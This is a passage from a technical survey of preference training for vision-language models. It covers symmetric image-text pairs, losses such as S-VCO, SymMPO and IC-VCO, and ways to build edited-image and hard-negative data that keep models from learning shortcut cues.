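Wu and colleagues suggest comparing the gain on each benchmark with the benchmark's visual dependency, which they define as the percentage by which the untrained model's score drops when it receives no images. On ScienceQA's science questions, the drop is only about 4%, so a gain there is weak evidence of better grounding. If training has improved grounding, the largest gains should appear on the benchmarks with the largest drops. Wu and colleagues found this pattern for their own method and, less strongly, for other preference methods. With ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers,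 gains tended to be smaller on benchmarks with larger drops.

The comparison is easy to make and more informative than an average score, but answer format can distort it. In their experiments, LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHalBench, which all use free-form answers, are among the benchmarks most dependent on images. A free-form score can drop to zero without images. On a four-option test, a model that normally scores 70% will still get about 25% by guessing, so its score can hardly drop by more than 64%. Free-form tests therefore tend to seem more dependent on images than they are. They also usually rely on a language model as judge, and preference training may improve the style that the judge rewards. Subtracting the guessing rate, as in $\rho_{\text{blind}}$, corrects for guessing but not for the effect of style on the judge's scores.

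Another approach is to drop the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly this way, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. The ranking of the models changed on two of them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The filtering is partly responsible for such a low score, because it keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. A model that repeated those answers would score zero. The filtering also removes questions that a model guessed by luck but would have answered correctly from the image. The filtered scores therefore allow comparison among the three models but don't measure how well any of them uses the image.

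Neither approach shows whether a gain came from the training images, because a model trained without images can improve most on questions that need a picture. The geometry experiment addresses this by varying the images in both training and testing, and a developer can do the same with preference data. The developer trains one copy of the model on the real pairs and another on the same pairs with blank images, then tests both with real images. Each test question comes with two pictures that require different answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both, so a model that gives the same answer regardless of the picture scores zero. The difference between the two copies' scores is the part of the gain that came from the training images. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows whether that difference is larger than the variation between runs.

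## Pairs in which every image and text is right once and wrong once

A model that ignores the picture gets no credit on a test question with two pictures that need different answers. Developers can arrange training data the same way, using symmetric pairs like the example with the dog, the cat and the sofa, so that every image and every text occurs in one correct and one incorrect combination.

### Why separate scores for image and text cancel

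Let $s(m,t)$ be the score that a model gives to image $m$ with text $t$. For CLIP it is the similarity of the two vectors. For a model in DPO training it is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the quantity that the loss compares. If $t_1$ belongs to $m_1$ and $t_2$ to $m_2$, a model has four comparisons to get right: the better text for each image and the better image for each text. Suppose it has learned only to prefer certain images and certain texts, so that $s(m,t) = a(m) + b(t)$. Then

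$$\begin{aligned}
s(m_1,t_1) - s(m_1,t_2) &= b(t_1) - b(t_2),\\
s(m_2,t_2) - s(m_2,t_1) &= b(t_2) - b(t_1),\\
s(m_1,t_1) - s(m_2,t_1) &= a(m_1) - a(m_2),\\
s(m_2,t_2) - s(m_1,t_2) &= a(m_2) - a(m_1).
\end{aligned}$$

A comparison is right if its difference is positive. The first two differences are negatives of each other, so at most one of them can be positive, and the same is true of the last two. Such a score is therefore right in at most two of the four comparisons, however strong the cues it is based on.

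Training does not even have a reason to learn these cues. For two opposite differences $d$ and $-d$, the DPO losses add up to

$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d) \;\ge\; 2\log 2,$$

with equality only when $d$ is zero. A preference of $d = 2$ gives a loss of 0.13 where the cue is right and 2.13 where it is wrong. The total of 2.25 is worse than the 1.39 of a model with no preference. One-sided data contain only the comparison where the cue is right, and there the same preference cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.13.

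Real models combine such preferences with some real matching. Writing $s_{ij}$ for $s(m_i,t_j)$, three numbers describe all four comparisons:

$$D = s_{11}+s_{22}-s_{12}-s_{21},\qquad A = \tfrac12(s_{11}+s_{12}-s_{21}-s_{22}),\qquad B = \tfrac12(s_{11}+s_{21}-s_{12}-s_{22}).$$

$A$ is the average advantage of the first image, $B$ is the average advantage of the first text, and $D$ is the part that depends on which text goes with which image. The margins are $D/2 \pm B$ for the two choices between texts and $D/2 \pm A$ for the two choices between images. All four choices are right only if $D/2$ is larger than both $|A|$ and $|B|$.

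The earlier log-probabilities for the dog caption (−20 with the dog picture, −19 with the cat picture) and the cat caption (−23 and −21) gave a $D$ of 1, and they also give an $A$ of −1.5 and a $B$ of 2.5. They contain some information about the match, but the cat picture and the dog caption each raise the log-probabilities by more than a correct match does, so the model gets only two of the four comparisons right.

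### The group score

The benchmark *Winoground* (2022) tests models with this arrangement, using two captions that contain the same words in a different order. An example counts toward the text score if the model picks the right caption for both images, toward the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and toward the group score if it does both. A model that scores pairs as $a(m)+b(t)$ never meets the group criterion. A model that scores pairs at random meets it one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores put the two correct pairs on top.

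The group score can hide matching ability, though, since a model fails whenever one of its general preferences exceeds $D/2$. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposes an alternative called GroupMatch, which for two images and two captions requires only that $s_{11}+s_{22} > s_{12}+s_{21}$, i.e. that $D$ is positive. Random guessing then scores 50%. On Winoground, SigLIP-B16, a small CLIP-style model, has a group score of 10.25%, which is below chance for that score, but reaches 67% with GroupMatch. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 goes from 69.75% to 91.38%.

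Zhu and colleagues compare the 91.38% with an estimated human group score of 85.5%. They argue that the comparison is fair because a model can be fine-tuned on the matching it chose and will then pass the stricter group-score test too. But choosing a matching this way uses the knowledge that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. Someone who asks a model about a single photograph cannot supply that knowledge, and in that case the model's general preferences affect the answer. GroupMatch is better for testing whether a model has any information about the match, and the group score is better for testing whether that information outweighs the model's biases.

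### Attending to one image and rejecting the other

Wu and colleagues built their training loss, S-VCO, on the same arrangement. As they explain in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, most of their contrasting images come from inpainting, editing or generation, so a loss that always favours the original could teach a model to reject pictures for their style. Their loss compares each response under three conditions: with the matching image $m$, with the contradicting image $m'$, and with no image, written $\varnothing$. With $s$ as the DPO quantity from above, the two terms are

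$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m,y) = -\log\sigma\big(s(m,y) - s(\varnothing,y)\big),\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m',y) = -\log\sigma\big(s(\varnothing,y) - s(m',y)\big).$$

The attend term falls as training increases how much the matching image raises the response's probability relative to no image. The reject term falls as training increases how much the contradicting image lowers it. The no-image score enters the two terms with opposite signs, so changing that score alone does little to reduce their sum. If the scores for the two images differ by 2, the terms sum to 0.63 when the no-image score is halfway between them and 0.82 when it equals either one.

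The other half of the loss repeats both terms with the roles exchanged. The response $y'$, which describes $m'$, is now the correct one, and $m$ is the contradicting image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-VCO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m,y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m',y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m',y') + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m,y').$$

Suppose a model scores only the image. Let $u$ be the advantage of $m$ over no image and $v$ the advantage of $m'$. The first two terms have margins of $u$ and $-v$, so the model can drive both losses towards zero by favouring original images and penalising edited ones. The flipped half adds margins of $v$ and $-u$, so the four losses always add up to at least $4\log 2$, their total at the start of training.

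Wu and colleagues tested the flipped half on LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Their dataset, MVC, has about 11,000 symmetric pairs. The first column of results gives the average relative change across nine measures from eight benchmarks. MMVP tests small visual differences.

| Training | Average change (%) | Hallucinated answers on MMHalBench (%) | MMVP (%) | MM-Vet |
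|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46 | 69.0 | 41.0 |
| S-VCO | +8.59 | 35 | 73.0 | 44.0 |
| S-VCO on unfiltered pairs with their original captions | +6.83 | 35 | 71.3 | 40.6 |
| S-VCO without the flipped half | +5.98 | 39 | 71.7 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary DPO on MVC | +4.70 | 38 | 71.3 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both correct combinations | −1.96 | 46 | 67.7 | 38.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning used the same images and correct responses, so the benefit of S-VCO does not come only from learning two correct combinations per pair. Training on MVC's short answers may even have hurt the model on benchmarks that require longer ones.

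The evidence for symmetry itself is the difference between 8.59% and 5.98%. It is weaker than it looks, because roughly half of the difference comes from the two MMHalBench measures, which rest on 96 questions. The drop from 39% to 35% is about four answers. Without those two measures, the averages would be about 5.0% and 3.5%, still in favour of symmetry. For each method, Wu and colleagues also chose which of about 22 checkpoints saved during training to report, based on its average on these same benchmarks. This raises every score a little and adds noise to the differences.

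Removing the flipped half also halves the number of comparisons, so the one-sided model had less to learn from. A fairer control would give the one-sided model twice as many pairs. The experiment supports using both halves but does not show how much of the gain comes from blocking a shortcut.

### Matching edited images with rewritten texts

The algebra rules out scores that add a judgement of the image to a judgement of the text. It does not rule out a score that compares *how* the two were made. Suppose a developer starts from a photograph with its caption, edits the photograph, and has a language model rewrite the caption to fit. Let $u(m)$ be +1 for an edited image and −1 for an original one, and let $v(t)$ be +1 for a rewritten text and −1 for an original one. The score

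$$s(m,t) = k\,u(m)\,v(t),\qquad k>0,$$

is $k$ for both correct combinations and $-k$ for both incorrect ones. It gets all four comparisons right, with $A$ and $B$ at zero and $D$ at $4k$, and it contains nothing about dogs or cats. This follows from the design, whatever the model or the loss. It is the visual counterpart of the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI, where only the combination of two words gave away the label.

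How far a model can exploit this pattern depends on the traces that editing leaves. The data of Deng and colleagues has the pattern, since an edited image always comes with a rewritten response, but the rewriting changes as few words as possible and so leaves little trace in the text. In MVC, GPT-4o rephrased both texts of every pair, so they no longer differ in authorship. They may still differ in plausibility. If edits tend to produce unusual scenes, a model can match the odder image with the odder text.

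BiVLC comes closest to measuring how often matching by origin succeeds. Miranda and colleagues' detectors matched captions to images by origin in 66.7% of its examples when they used features from the original CLIP, and in 75.0% when they used features from the CLIP model trained on TROHN-Img. Because the image detector makes no mistakes, these are also the shares of examples in which matching by origin gives a positive $D$. With the TROHN-Img model's features, a rule that ignores content would therefore score 75.0% on GroupMatch.

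Its group score would be only 26.4%, because the better text detector was right on 61.3% of single captions. Origin matching can more easily lower a loss that compares two texts under one image than a loss that compares two images under one text, because the first depends only on how the two texts rank.

These figures show what a model could achieve with this cue on one benchmark. Nobody appears to have measured whether models trained on symmetric preference pairs use it. A developer could test this with held-out pairs that cross the origins, matching the photograph with a machine-written description and the edited picture with a human-written one. If $D$ is much smaller on these pairs than on ordinary pairs of the same difficulty, the model has been matching images and texts by origin.

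#### Making origin independent of the match

Editing dogs into cats in half of the pairs and cats into dogs in the other half does not help, because the edited image still belongs with the rewritten text in every pair. The link between the two origins has to vary. If the edited image belongs with the rewritten text in half of the pairs and with the original text in the other half, origin matching has a margin of $d$ as often as $-d$, and the inequality from the start of the section applies to it too. Alternatively, the developer can put every image through the same editor and every text through the same language model, so that origin does not vary.

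Li and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*, come close to the first solution in training data for CLIP. A language model writes one true and one false variant of each real caption, and an image generator draws a picture for each variant. They wrote true variants as well as false ones so that a model could not recognise false captions by artifacts alone. Their loss treats these combinations as matching:

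| | Real caption | True variant | False variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | match | match | no match |
| Picture of the true variant | match | match | no match |
| Picture of the false variant | no match | no match | match |

Without the true variant, only the four corners of the table remain, and whether an image and text match can always be predicted from their origins. When the variant is included, three of the five combinations with the same origin match, as do two of the four with different origins. A rule that accepts a combination only when the origins agree is then right in five cases out of nine, no better than accepting everything.

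The larger table has its own weakness: the false variant and its picture each have only one match, while the other items have two. A model that can recognise the false scene as unusual could reject every combination containing either item, accept the rest, and be right in eight cases out of nine. Adding a second caption and a second picture for the false scene would restore the balance.

True variants can also be mislabeled. In one example from Li and Li, the supposedly true caption adds passengers getting on a bus. Their loss omits a comparison when the supposed match scores far below the supposed mismatch. This removes some of these errors but may also remove correct examples that are very hard for the model. They report that the whole method raised CLIP's average accuracy on four benchmarks by more than 8%, but this figure does not isolate the effect of the true variants.

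*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath et al.) applies the same remedy to text only. Its hard positives, which are reworded captions that are still correct, stop a model from treating every reworded caption as false. They do not address edited pictures, because all the images in the paper are originals.

### The term left over when the images differ

Losses that compare two images under one response, S-VCO among them, omit the partition-function term

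$$c = \beta\log\frac{Z(m,x)}{Z(m',x)},$$

which nobody can compute in practice. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, raised this objection a year before Deng and colleagues.

Omitting $c$ does limited damage in a symmetric pair, because $c$ depends on the images and the prompt but not on the response, and so behaves like an image preference. The exact margins are $D/2 + A + c$ and $D/2 - A - c$, so the omission shifts them by equal amounts in opposite directions and leaves their sum, $D$, unchanged. But the approximate loss pushes $A$ towards zero, whereas the exact loss would push it towards $-c$, so the model has to even out its scores between the two images without a theoretical reason.

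#### Comparing responses under each image

Liu and colleagues keep the symmetric pair but group the four scores by image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(m,y) - s(m,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(s(m',y') - s(m',y)\big).$$

Each comparison now has a single image, so $Z$ cancels exactly, as does any image preference. A text preference helps in one comparison and hurts in the other. The method, SymMPO, takes as $m'$ the most similar photograph in the dataset according to CLIP. Neither image is edited, and one pipeline of models writes the correct responses for both, so a model can't match images to responses by their origin.

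Another term penalises the squared difference between the two margins. Liu and colleagues justify it on the grounds that similar images should produce similar margins. But in the notation above the margins are $D/2 + B$ and $D/2 - B$, so the penalty is $4B^2$ up to a constant factor, which directly penalises a general preference for one of the texts.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same data with three methods. SymMPO scored highest on MMHalBench, with 2.89, compared with 2.71 for the image-contrast method of Wang and colleagues and 2.44 for ordinary DPO. The ranking was the same on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where accuracy was 82.6%, 80.6% and 71.3%. On Object HalBench, however, ordinary DPO was clearly the best, with hallucinations in 12.9% of responses, compared with 19.5% for SymMPO and 19.9% for the image-contrast method. Liu and colleagues suspect that the captions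 they used to build the responses lacked fine detail.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ helped on most measures. Removing it lowered the MMHalBench score to 2.53 and AMBER accuracy to 81.7%, but improved the Object HalBench figure to 18.1%.

#### Placing both images in one context

IC-VCO, the method in which Deng and colleagues put both images into one input, also compares responses. Let $\hat x$ be the prompt that tells the model to respond to $m$, and let $s_M(\hat x,y)$ be the DPO quantity for response $y$ when the model receives this prompt with the image sequence $M = [m, m']$. The loss is

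$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_M(\hat x,y) - s_M(\hat x,y')\big).$$

A second loss uses the prompt $\hat x'$, which points to $m'$, and makes $y'$ the correct response. Both responses in each comparison share the same images and prompt, so $Z(M,\hat x)$ cancels. The two losses differ only in which image the prompt selects and, as a result, which response is correct.

Users normally supply one image, so Deng and colleagues also train with an ordinary single-image DPO loss. They use the two-image preference as a target for the single-image one, but only when the two-image version ranks the responses correctly and with more confidence. Leaving out the single-image part lowered the average benchmark score from 63.35 to 62.69, and leaving out only the target lowered it to 63.04.

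The order of the images is random because position affects accuracy. Late in training, the two-image version was 8.4 points more accurate when the selected image came second. For the single-image version, the difference was 0.6 points.

Even with the shared context, a model can match the edited image with the rewritten text by detecting that both were altered. The context may even make traces of editing easier to find, because the model can compare the edited image directly with the original.

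#### How much the mismatch costs

Since $c$ cannot be computed, Deng and colleagues estimated its effect by experiment. In the single-image setting, they compared ordinary DPO, which varies the response, with a version that varies the image and leaves out $c$. The second version, which has the mismatch, scored 1.97 points lower on average when the contrasting images were fully synthetic and 0.56 points lower when they were edited photographs. In the two-image setting, they recreated a mismatch by comparing the same response under $\hat x$ and $\hat x'$, which also lowered the score, but by less.

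The pattern fits the objection. An edited photograph resembles the original more than a new picture does, so the two partition functions should be closer and $c$ smaller. Changing a few words of the prompt should change them even less. But besides the missing term, the two single-image versions also differ in their task, since one learns to choose between texts and the other between images. Deng and colleagues' formula for the image version is also one-sided, so a model can reject synthetic pictures by their appearance, which is harder to do with edited ones. Both explanations predict a larger loss on synthetic images.

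In the same experiments, the method of Wang and colleagues scored 1.3 points above ordinary DPO on the synthetic data. Their method adds the mismatched comparison and a stabilising term to ordinary DPO, so the figures are not a reason for developers to avoid comparing images.

### One image with two prompts

Preference data for image-generation reward models has the opposite problem from most preference data for vision-language models. These reward models score how well a generated picture fits a prompt and how good it looks. Developers train them on pairs of pictures for the same prompt. The better picture may be sharper or prettier as well as more accurate, so a model can choose correctly in many pairs by appearance alone.

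Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that this training damages abilities the model already had. HPSv3, a reward model trained on more than a million pairs, averaged 76.5% on eight tests of composition, position and counting, where guessing gives 50%. The vision-language model its developers started from averaged 89.4%.

Their remedy is a preference pair called a CrossPair, with one image and two prompts, one correct and one incorrect. They split the reward into $r(m,t) = a(m) + h(m,t)$, where $a(m)$ is the image's average reward over all prompts and $h(m,t)$ is the remainder. Both candidates have the same image, so $a(m)$ cancels and the image's beauty cannot affect the comparison. They converted existing question-answering and caption data into 37,444 CrossPairs and mixed them with 119,765 ordinary pairs.

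They then fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with two billion parameters. The last row of the table shows a control that used the same visual data for ordinary question-answering training. MJ-Bench contains pairs of generated images, and people judged which image in each pair fits the prompt better.

| Training | Human preferences (%) | Eight visual tests (%) | MJ-Bench, fit to prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
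| None | 55.3 | 85.4 | – |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 66.3 | 78.4 | 62.4 |
| Ordinary pairs and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary pairs and question answering | 65.2 | 82.2 | – |

CrossPairs restored the average on the visual tests without worsening predictions of human preferences. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 92.2% on one test of spatial relations but fell from 78.9% to 74.5% on another.

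A CrossPair is the top row of the sofa table, so it removes image cues and leaves text cues in place. The remainder $h(m,t)$ can still contain a preference for certain prompts, $b(t)$, and the two prompts differ. Su and colleagues made most of the incorrect prompts by rule, and the rules suggest which cues to look for:

- For counting, they raised or lowered the true number by one. If pictures with three objects are twice as common as pictures with four, a blind model that prefers "three" is right in two thirds of the pairs that contrast those numbers.
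- For position, they reversed relations such as left and right or above and under. Left and right are about equally plausible in most scenes, but a lamp is more often above a table than under it.
- For attributes, they swapped properties between objects in computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. A red cube is as ordinary as a blue one there, so plausibility should reveal little.

Most of the eight visual tests also pair one image with a true and a false text, so a model could use the same cues to score well on them. MJ-Bench pairs two pictures with the same prompt, so $b(t)$ cancels and those cues cannot help. The rise from 62.4% to 68.0% on MJ-Bench is therefore better evidence that the model learned to compare picture with prompt. The model improved by 8.9 points on counting and 6.9 points on actions, which none of the rules cover.

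The same cancellation limits the harm when a reward model is used, because the model normally ranks pictures for one prompt, and a preference for certain prompts adds the same amount to every candidate's score. The main harm of a text cue is that the model learns less from the pair than it could. Su and colleagues also used their reward models to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With CrossPairs, the generator's accuracy reached 61.5% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers and positions. With the reward model trained only on ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from about 46% to 39% during training.

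Closing the remaining gap would require adding to each pair a second image that matches the incorrect prompt. ColorSwap, one of the sources in the mixture, already has such images. Its prompts come in twos, such as a black mug with red liquid and a red mug with black liquid, and each prompt has its own image. ColorSwap supplies 2,000 pairs, or 1.3% of the mixture.

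## Matching negatives to positives in content, style and source

Symmetric pairs remove the reward for preferring certain images or texts, but a model can still use traces of editing to match an edited image with a rewritten text. Developers therefore also try to make the two sides of a pair differ only in the fact the model should check.

### Editing one detail of a photograph

Deng and colleagues started with about 21,400 examples from the SymMPO dataset to build the training data for IC-VCO. Each example has a photograph, a prompt, a correct response and a rejected response.

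1. A vision-language model, QwenVL-Plus, plans one local edit. If the rejected response contains a specific error, the planner tries to make that error true in the new picture. If the response mentions a dog that isn't there, for instance, the planner adds the dog. Otherwise the edit contradicts a detail of the correct response. The plan may not alter the background or the overall style.
2. The same model rewrites the correct response to fit the new picture, changing as few words as possible. A program records which tokens changed.
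3. Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, carries out the plan. It works on squares of 1,024 pixels, so a program adds white margins to the photograph beforehand, then removes them and restores the original size.
4. QwenVL-Plus inspects the result. It discards failed edits and pictures with unwanted changes, and it corrects small errors in the new response.

About 91% of the examples (19,453) remained. In 15,738 of them, the edit made an existing error true. This probably makes the pictures more plausible, because invented objects usually suit the scene. A picture that contains one will often look ordinary, unlike a picture of a couple cutting a pile of rocks.

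Deng and colleagues trained two open models with six methods, once on generated contrast images and once on their edited ones. The table shows how the scores changed when edited images replaced generated ones. The overall score averages five benchmarks, one of which includes AMBER's relation questions.

| Training method | Overall, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | Overall, LLaVA-OneVision | AMBER relations, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | AMBER relations, LLaVA-OneVision |
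|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | +0.08 | +1.11 | −2.51 | −1.86 |
| mDPO | +0.38 | +0.54 | −2.52 | +1.59 |
| V-DPO | +0.23 | +1.23 | −1.97 | −2.13 |
| S-VCO | +0.60 | +0.34 | −0.06 | −2.61 |
| SymMPO | +0.61 | +0.25 | −2.02 | +0.57 |
| IC-VCO | +0.52 | +0.56 | −5.09 | +0.76 |

All twelve overall scores rose slightly. Nine of the twelve relation scores fell, probably because only 828 of the edits change a relation.

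The two datasets also differ in more than their images. The edited one includes minimally rewritten responses and a record of the changed tokens, which lets the single-image part of the loss focus on those tokens. Without that record, IC-VCO's score on the edited data drops from 63.35 to 63.10. Its score on generated images was 62.83, so the record accounts for roughly half of the gain from using edited data. Ordinary DPO also scored higher on the edited data, although it never compares two images.

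During training, models ranked fewer of the edited pairs correctly than of the generated ones. This could be because the edited pairs contain fewer shortcuts. It could also be because more of them have wrong labels, which the checks may have missed since the same model planned and approved the edits.

### What image similarity can and cannot rule out

The edited images had a mean CLIP similarity to their originals of 94.72, compared with 72.88 for the generated images, where 100 means that the features point in the same direction. The high score for the edited images is good evidence that the scene stayed the same, but only weak evidence that editing left no detectable traces.

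To see why, let $f$ be the feature vector of a photograph, scaled to length 1. Suppose that editing adds the same vector $\delta$ to the features of every picture, at right angles to $f$. The similarity between the original and the edited picture is then

$$\frac{f\cdot(f+\delta)}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert f+\delta\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lVert\delta\rVert^2}},$$

which is 0.947 if $\delta$ has a length of 0.34. Now let a detector score each picture by the product of its features with $\delta$. The edited picture always scores higher than the original, because

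$$\delta\cdot(f+\delta) - \delta\cdot f = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 > 0.$$

A dataset could therefore reach the similarity that Deng and colleagues report and still let an image-only model pick out the edited picture every time. Real edits won't shift the features so uniformly, but they will probably leave some regular trace, because the whole photograph goes through the editor and is resized twice, while the original goes through neither step. Deng and colleagues mention editing artifacts as a risk but report no image-only probe, which would have measured the problem directly.

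Wu and colleagues applied nearly the opposite criterion to MVC, the dataset used for S-VCO. They kept a pair only if its two images were visually different, with a DINOv2 similarity below 0.5. This criterion is also reasonable, because an edit that changes only a few pixels may disappear when the image encoder shrinks the picture, and the model is then trained to respond to a difference it cannot detect. But a low similarity does not show where the images differ, so a picture with the right change and a new background would pass. The published comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the version without the filter also kept the original captions.

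The two criteria test different things, and a developer could apply both by measuring similarity separately inside and outside the edited region. The model's own encoder should detect a clear change inside the region, while the rest of the image should be nearly identical to the original.

### Rules for choosing an edit

The planner matters as much as the editor, since some facts can't be changed cleanly. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, wrote down explicit rules for it. They were training small "student" models to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model, and wanted pairs of pictures for which the same question has different answers. Their planner receives a photograph, a question with four options, and the correct option. It picks a wrong option that a single edit could make true, subject to these rules:

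- The edit changes one object or one attribute.
- Afterwards the new answer is clearly true and the old one clearly false.
- The edit doesn't depend on tiny details, a new camera angle or a major rearrangement of the scene.
- The instruction to the editor describes what is there now and what should replace it in the same pose, size and position. It also lists everything that must stay the same.

The editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, produced a usable picture for 4,396 of 5,079 candidates (86.6%). Another model then checked the pairs and rejected about a third of them, leaving 2,959 (58.3% of the candidates). Some of these may still be ambiguous, because the prompt that Sun and colleagues print for the checker includes both pictures and the editing instruction but not the question. An edit can therefore follow the instruction and pass the check even though the old answer is still defensible.

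The pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the question. The editor returns a 1,024-pixel square whatever the shape of the photograph, so unless a developer restores the shape, the dimensions alone identify the edited picture. Questions about the edited pictures are also easier. Before training, the student Qwen3.5-4B answered 79.5% of the questions correctly for edited pictures and 62.0% for originals. The far larger DeepSeek-V4.1 answered 79.6% and 54.4% correctly. The rule against tiny details may explain this, since it makes the edited fact conspicuous, while the original fact can be as obscure as the source dataset allowed.

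Adding edited pictures to the training data helped only when the loss also required the student's probabilities to change between the original and edited pictures as the teacher's did. Training on the original pictures alone raised the share of test pairs with both answers right from 47.6% to 60.6%. Adding the edited pictures as separate examples gave 59.1%, and adding the loss requirement gave 65.8%. The test pairs came from the same editor as the training pairs, but the average on seven ordinary benchmarks followed the same order, at 79.8%, 79.4% and 81.0%.

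### Rewriting a response without changing its length or style

Text can also be edited locally, by changing only the relevant words in a response. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) used this method to make 30,000 pairs of correct and incorrect responses from LLaVA's training data. They removed questions poorly suited to the method, such as multiple-choice questions, and sorted the rest into ten types of task. They then gave GPT-4o each question and its correct response, without the image, and had it insert an error suited to the task. For example, it rewrote "There are four planes visible in the image" to say that there were six.

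Two precautions are meant to limit word-level cues. The prompts differ by task, because general prompts had led GPT-4o to add irrelevant changes and extra words. For colours, counts and captions, the prompt also included a regularly updated list of replacements that GPT-4o had used too often. Without such a list, a colour that GPT-4o overused as a replacement could identify the rejected response.

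Wadhawan and colleagues compared the resulting dataset with four other machine-generated preference datasets. The first column of numbers gives the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other.

| Dataset | Word changes between responses | Average difference in length (tokens) | Rejected response longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79 |
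| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 59 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 62 |

VaPR has by far the closest responses, but it has the worst figure in the table's last column. When the rejected response is longer, it is longer by only about one token on average. A classifier can still use a difference that small if it is consistent. The figures suggest that always choosing the shorter response would be right for 79% of the pairs. The true share may be lower, because the two percentages for each dataset add up to 100, so the 79% may include pairs of equal length.

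In one printed example, a man standing "next to the baby elephant in the water" becomes a man "far away from the baby elephant, near the edge of the water", which lengthens the sentence from 12 words to 16. A developer can correct for such length differences by asking for several edits per response and choosing among them so that the rejected side is longer as often as it is shorter, since making the average difference small is not enough.

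Neither measurement covers plausibility. GPT-4o also could not check its errors against the picture, although human reviewers found that 97% of 500 sampled pairs met the criteria for a hard negative.

Training on VaPR raised the average over ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL. The most relevant benchmark is NaturalBench, which combines paired images with paired questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on it rose from 12.7 to 14.5, and the 13B version's from 14.9 to 18.2. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct responses lowered both scores, so the gain came from the contrast with the rejected responses. The published POVID model scored 13.1, but it differs from the VaPR model in more than the style of its negatives.

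When trained on POVID, the model soon ranked every training pair correctly, while on VaPR its accuracy rose more slowly and did not reach 100%. These training curves fit the earlier finding that a text-only reward model can solve nearly all of POVID.

An open model can also do the editing. When Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4o, the responses differed somewhat more from each other, with 10 word changes and a length difference of 6 tokens, but the trained models kept 99% of the performance.

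### Wrong answers that a language prior favours

If a blind model succeeds by choosing the more plausible text, one countermeasure is to make the wrong answer the more plausible one. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had the model generate such answers itself. They took questions from the preference dataset RLAIF-V, masked the image, and had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer from the text alone. In their example, the picture shows a polar bear and the question is whether the bear is white. Without the picture, the model answers that the bear is brown, and this answer becomes an additional rejected response. The extended dataset, RLAIF-V-Bias, also includes rejected responses generated with the question masked, which tend to be full of irrelevant visual detail.

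A blind answer is sometimes right by luck. If the picture had shown a brown bear, "brown" would have been correct, and training would have penalised a true response. Zhang and colleagues treat such cases as label noise and replace the DPO loss for the new pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1-\sigma(u)^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

where $u$ is the margin between the two responses that DPO also uses. As $q$ approaches zero, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(u)$, which is ordinary DPO. Differentiating shows what $q$ does. A pair's weight in an update is $1-\sigma(u)$ under DPO and $\sigma(u)^q\,(1-\sigma(u))$ under the new loss. Take a pair that the model ranks the "wrong" way by a margin of 2. Its weight is 0.88 under DPO and 0.30 with $q = 0.5$. Under DPO it counts 1.8 times as much as a pair with no margin, and under the new loss only 0.9 times as much.

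This keeps the model from being trained against blind answers that happen to be correct and that it rightly prefers. But a model also ranks a pair the wrong way when its language prior is strong and mistaken, and the dataset is meant to correct those errors. The loss reduces the weight of both kinds of pair because they can have the same margin. Zhang and colleagues set $q$ from the average margin of each batch, which doesn't solve this problem. For questions with short answers, checking the blind answer against the known correct one would be a more direct remedy.

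On VLind-Bench, a test of reliance on language priors, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 25.4 after DPO on RLAIF-V. Adding the blind answers as further rejected responses raised the score to 29.9, and the new loss raised it to 36.4. The share of responses containing hallucinations on Object HalBench fell from 32.0% to 28.0%. Adding the question-masked responses as well raised the VLind-Bench score to 44.0 and lowered the Object HalBench rate to 25.7%.

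The chosen and blind responses still come from different sources. The chosen responses come from RLAIF-V, which selected them using feedback from several open models. The blind responses come from one model working without an image, so any pattern typical of its output under that condition marks them as rejected.

#### Why the typical answer can become the wrong one

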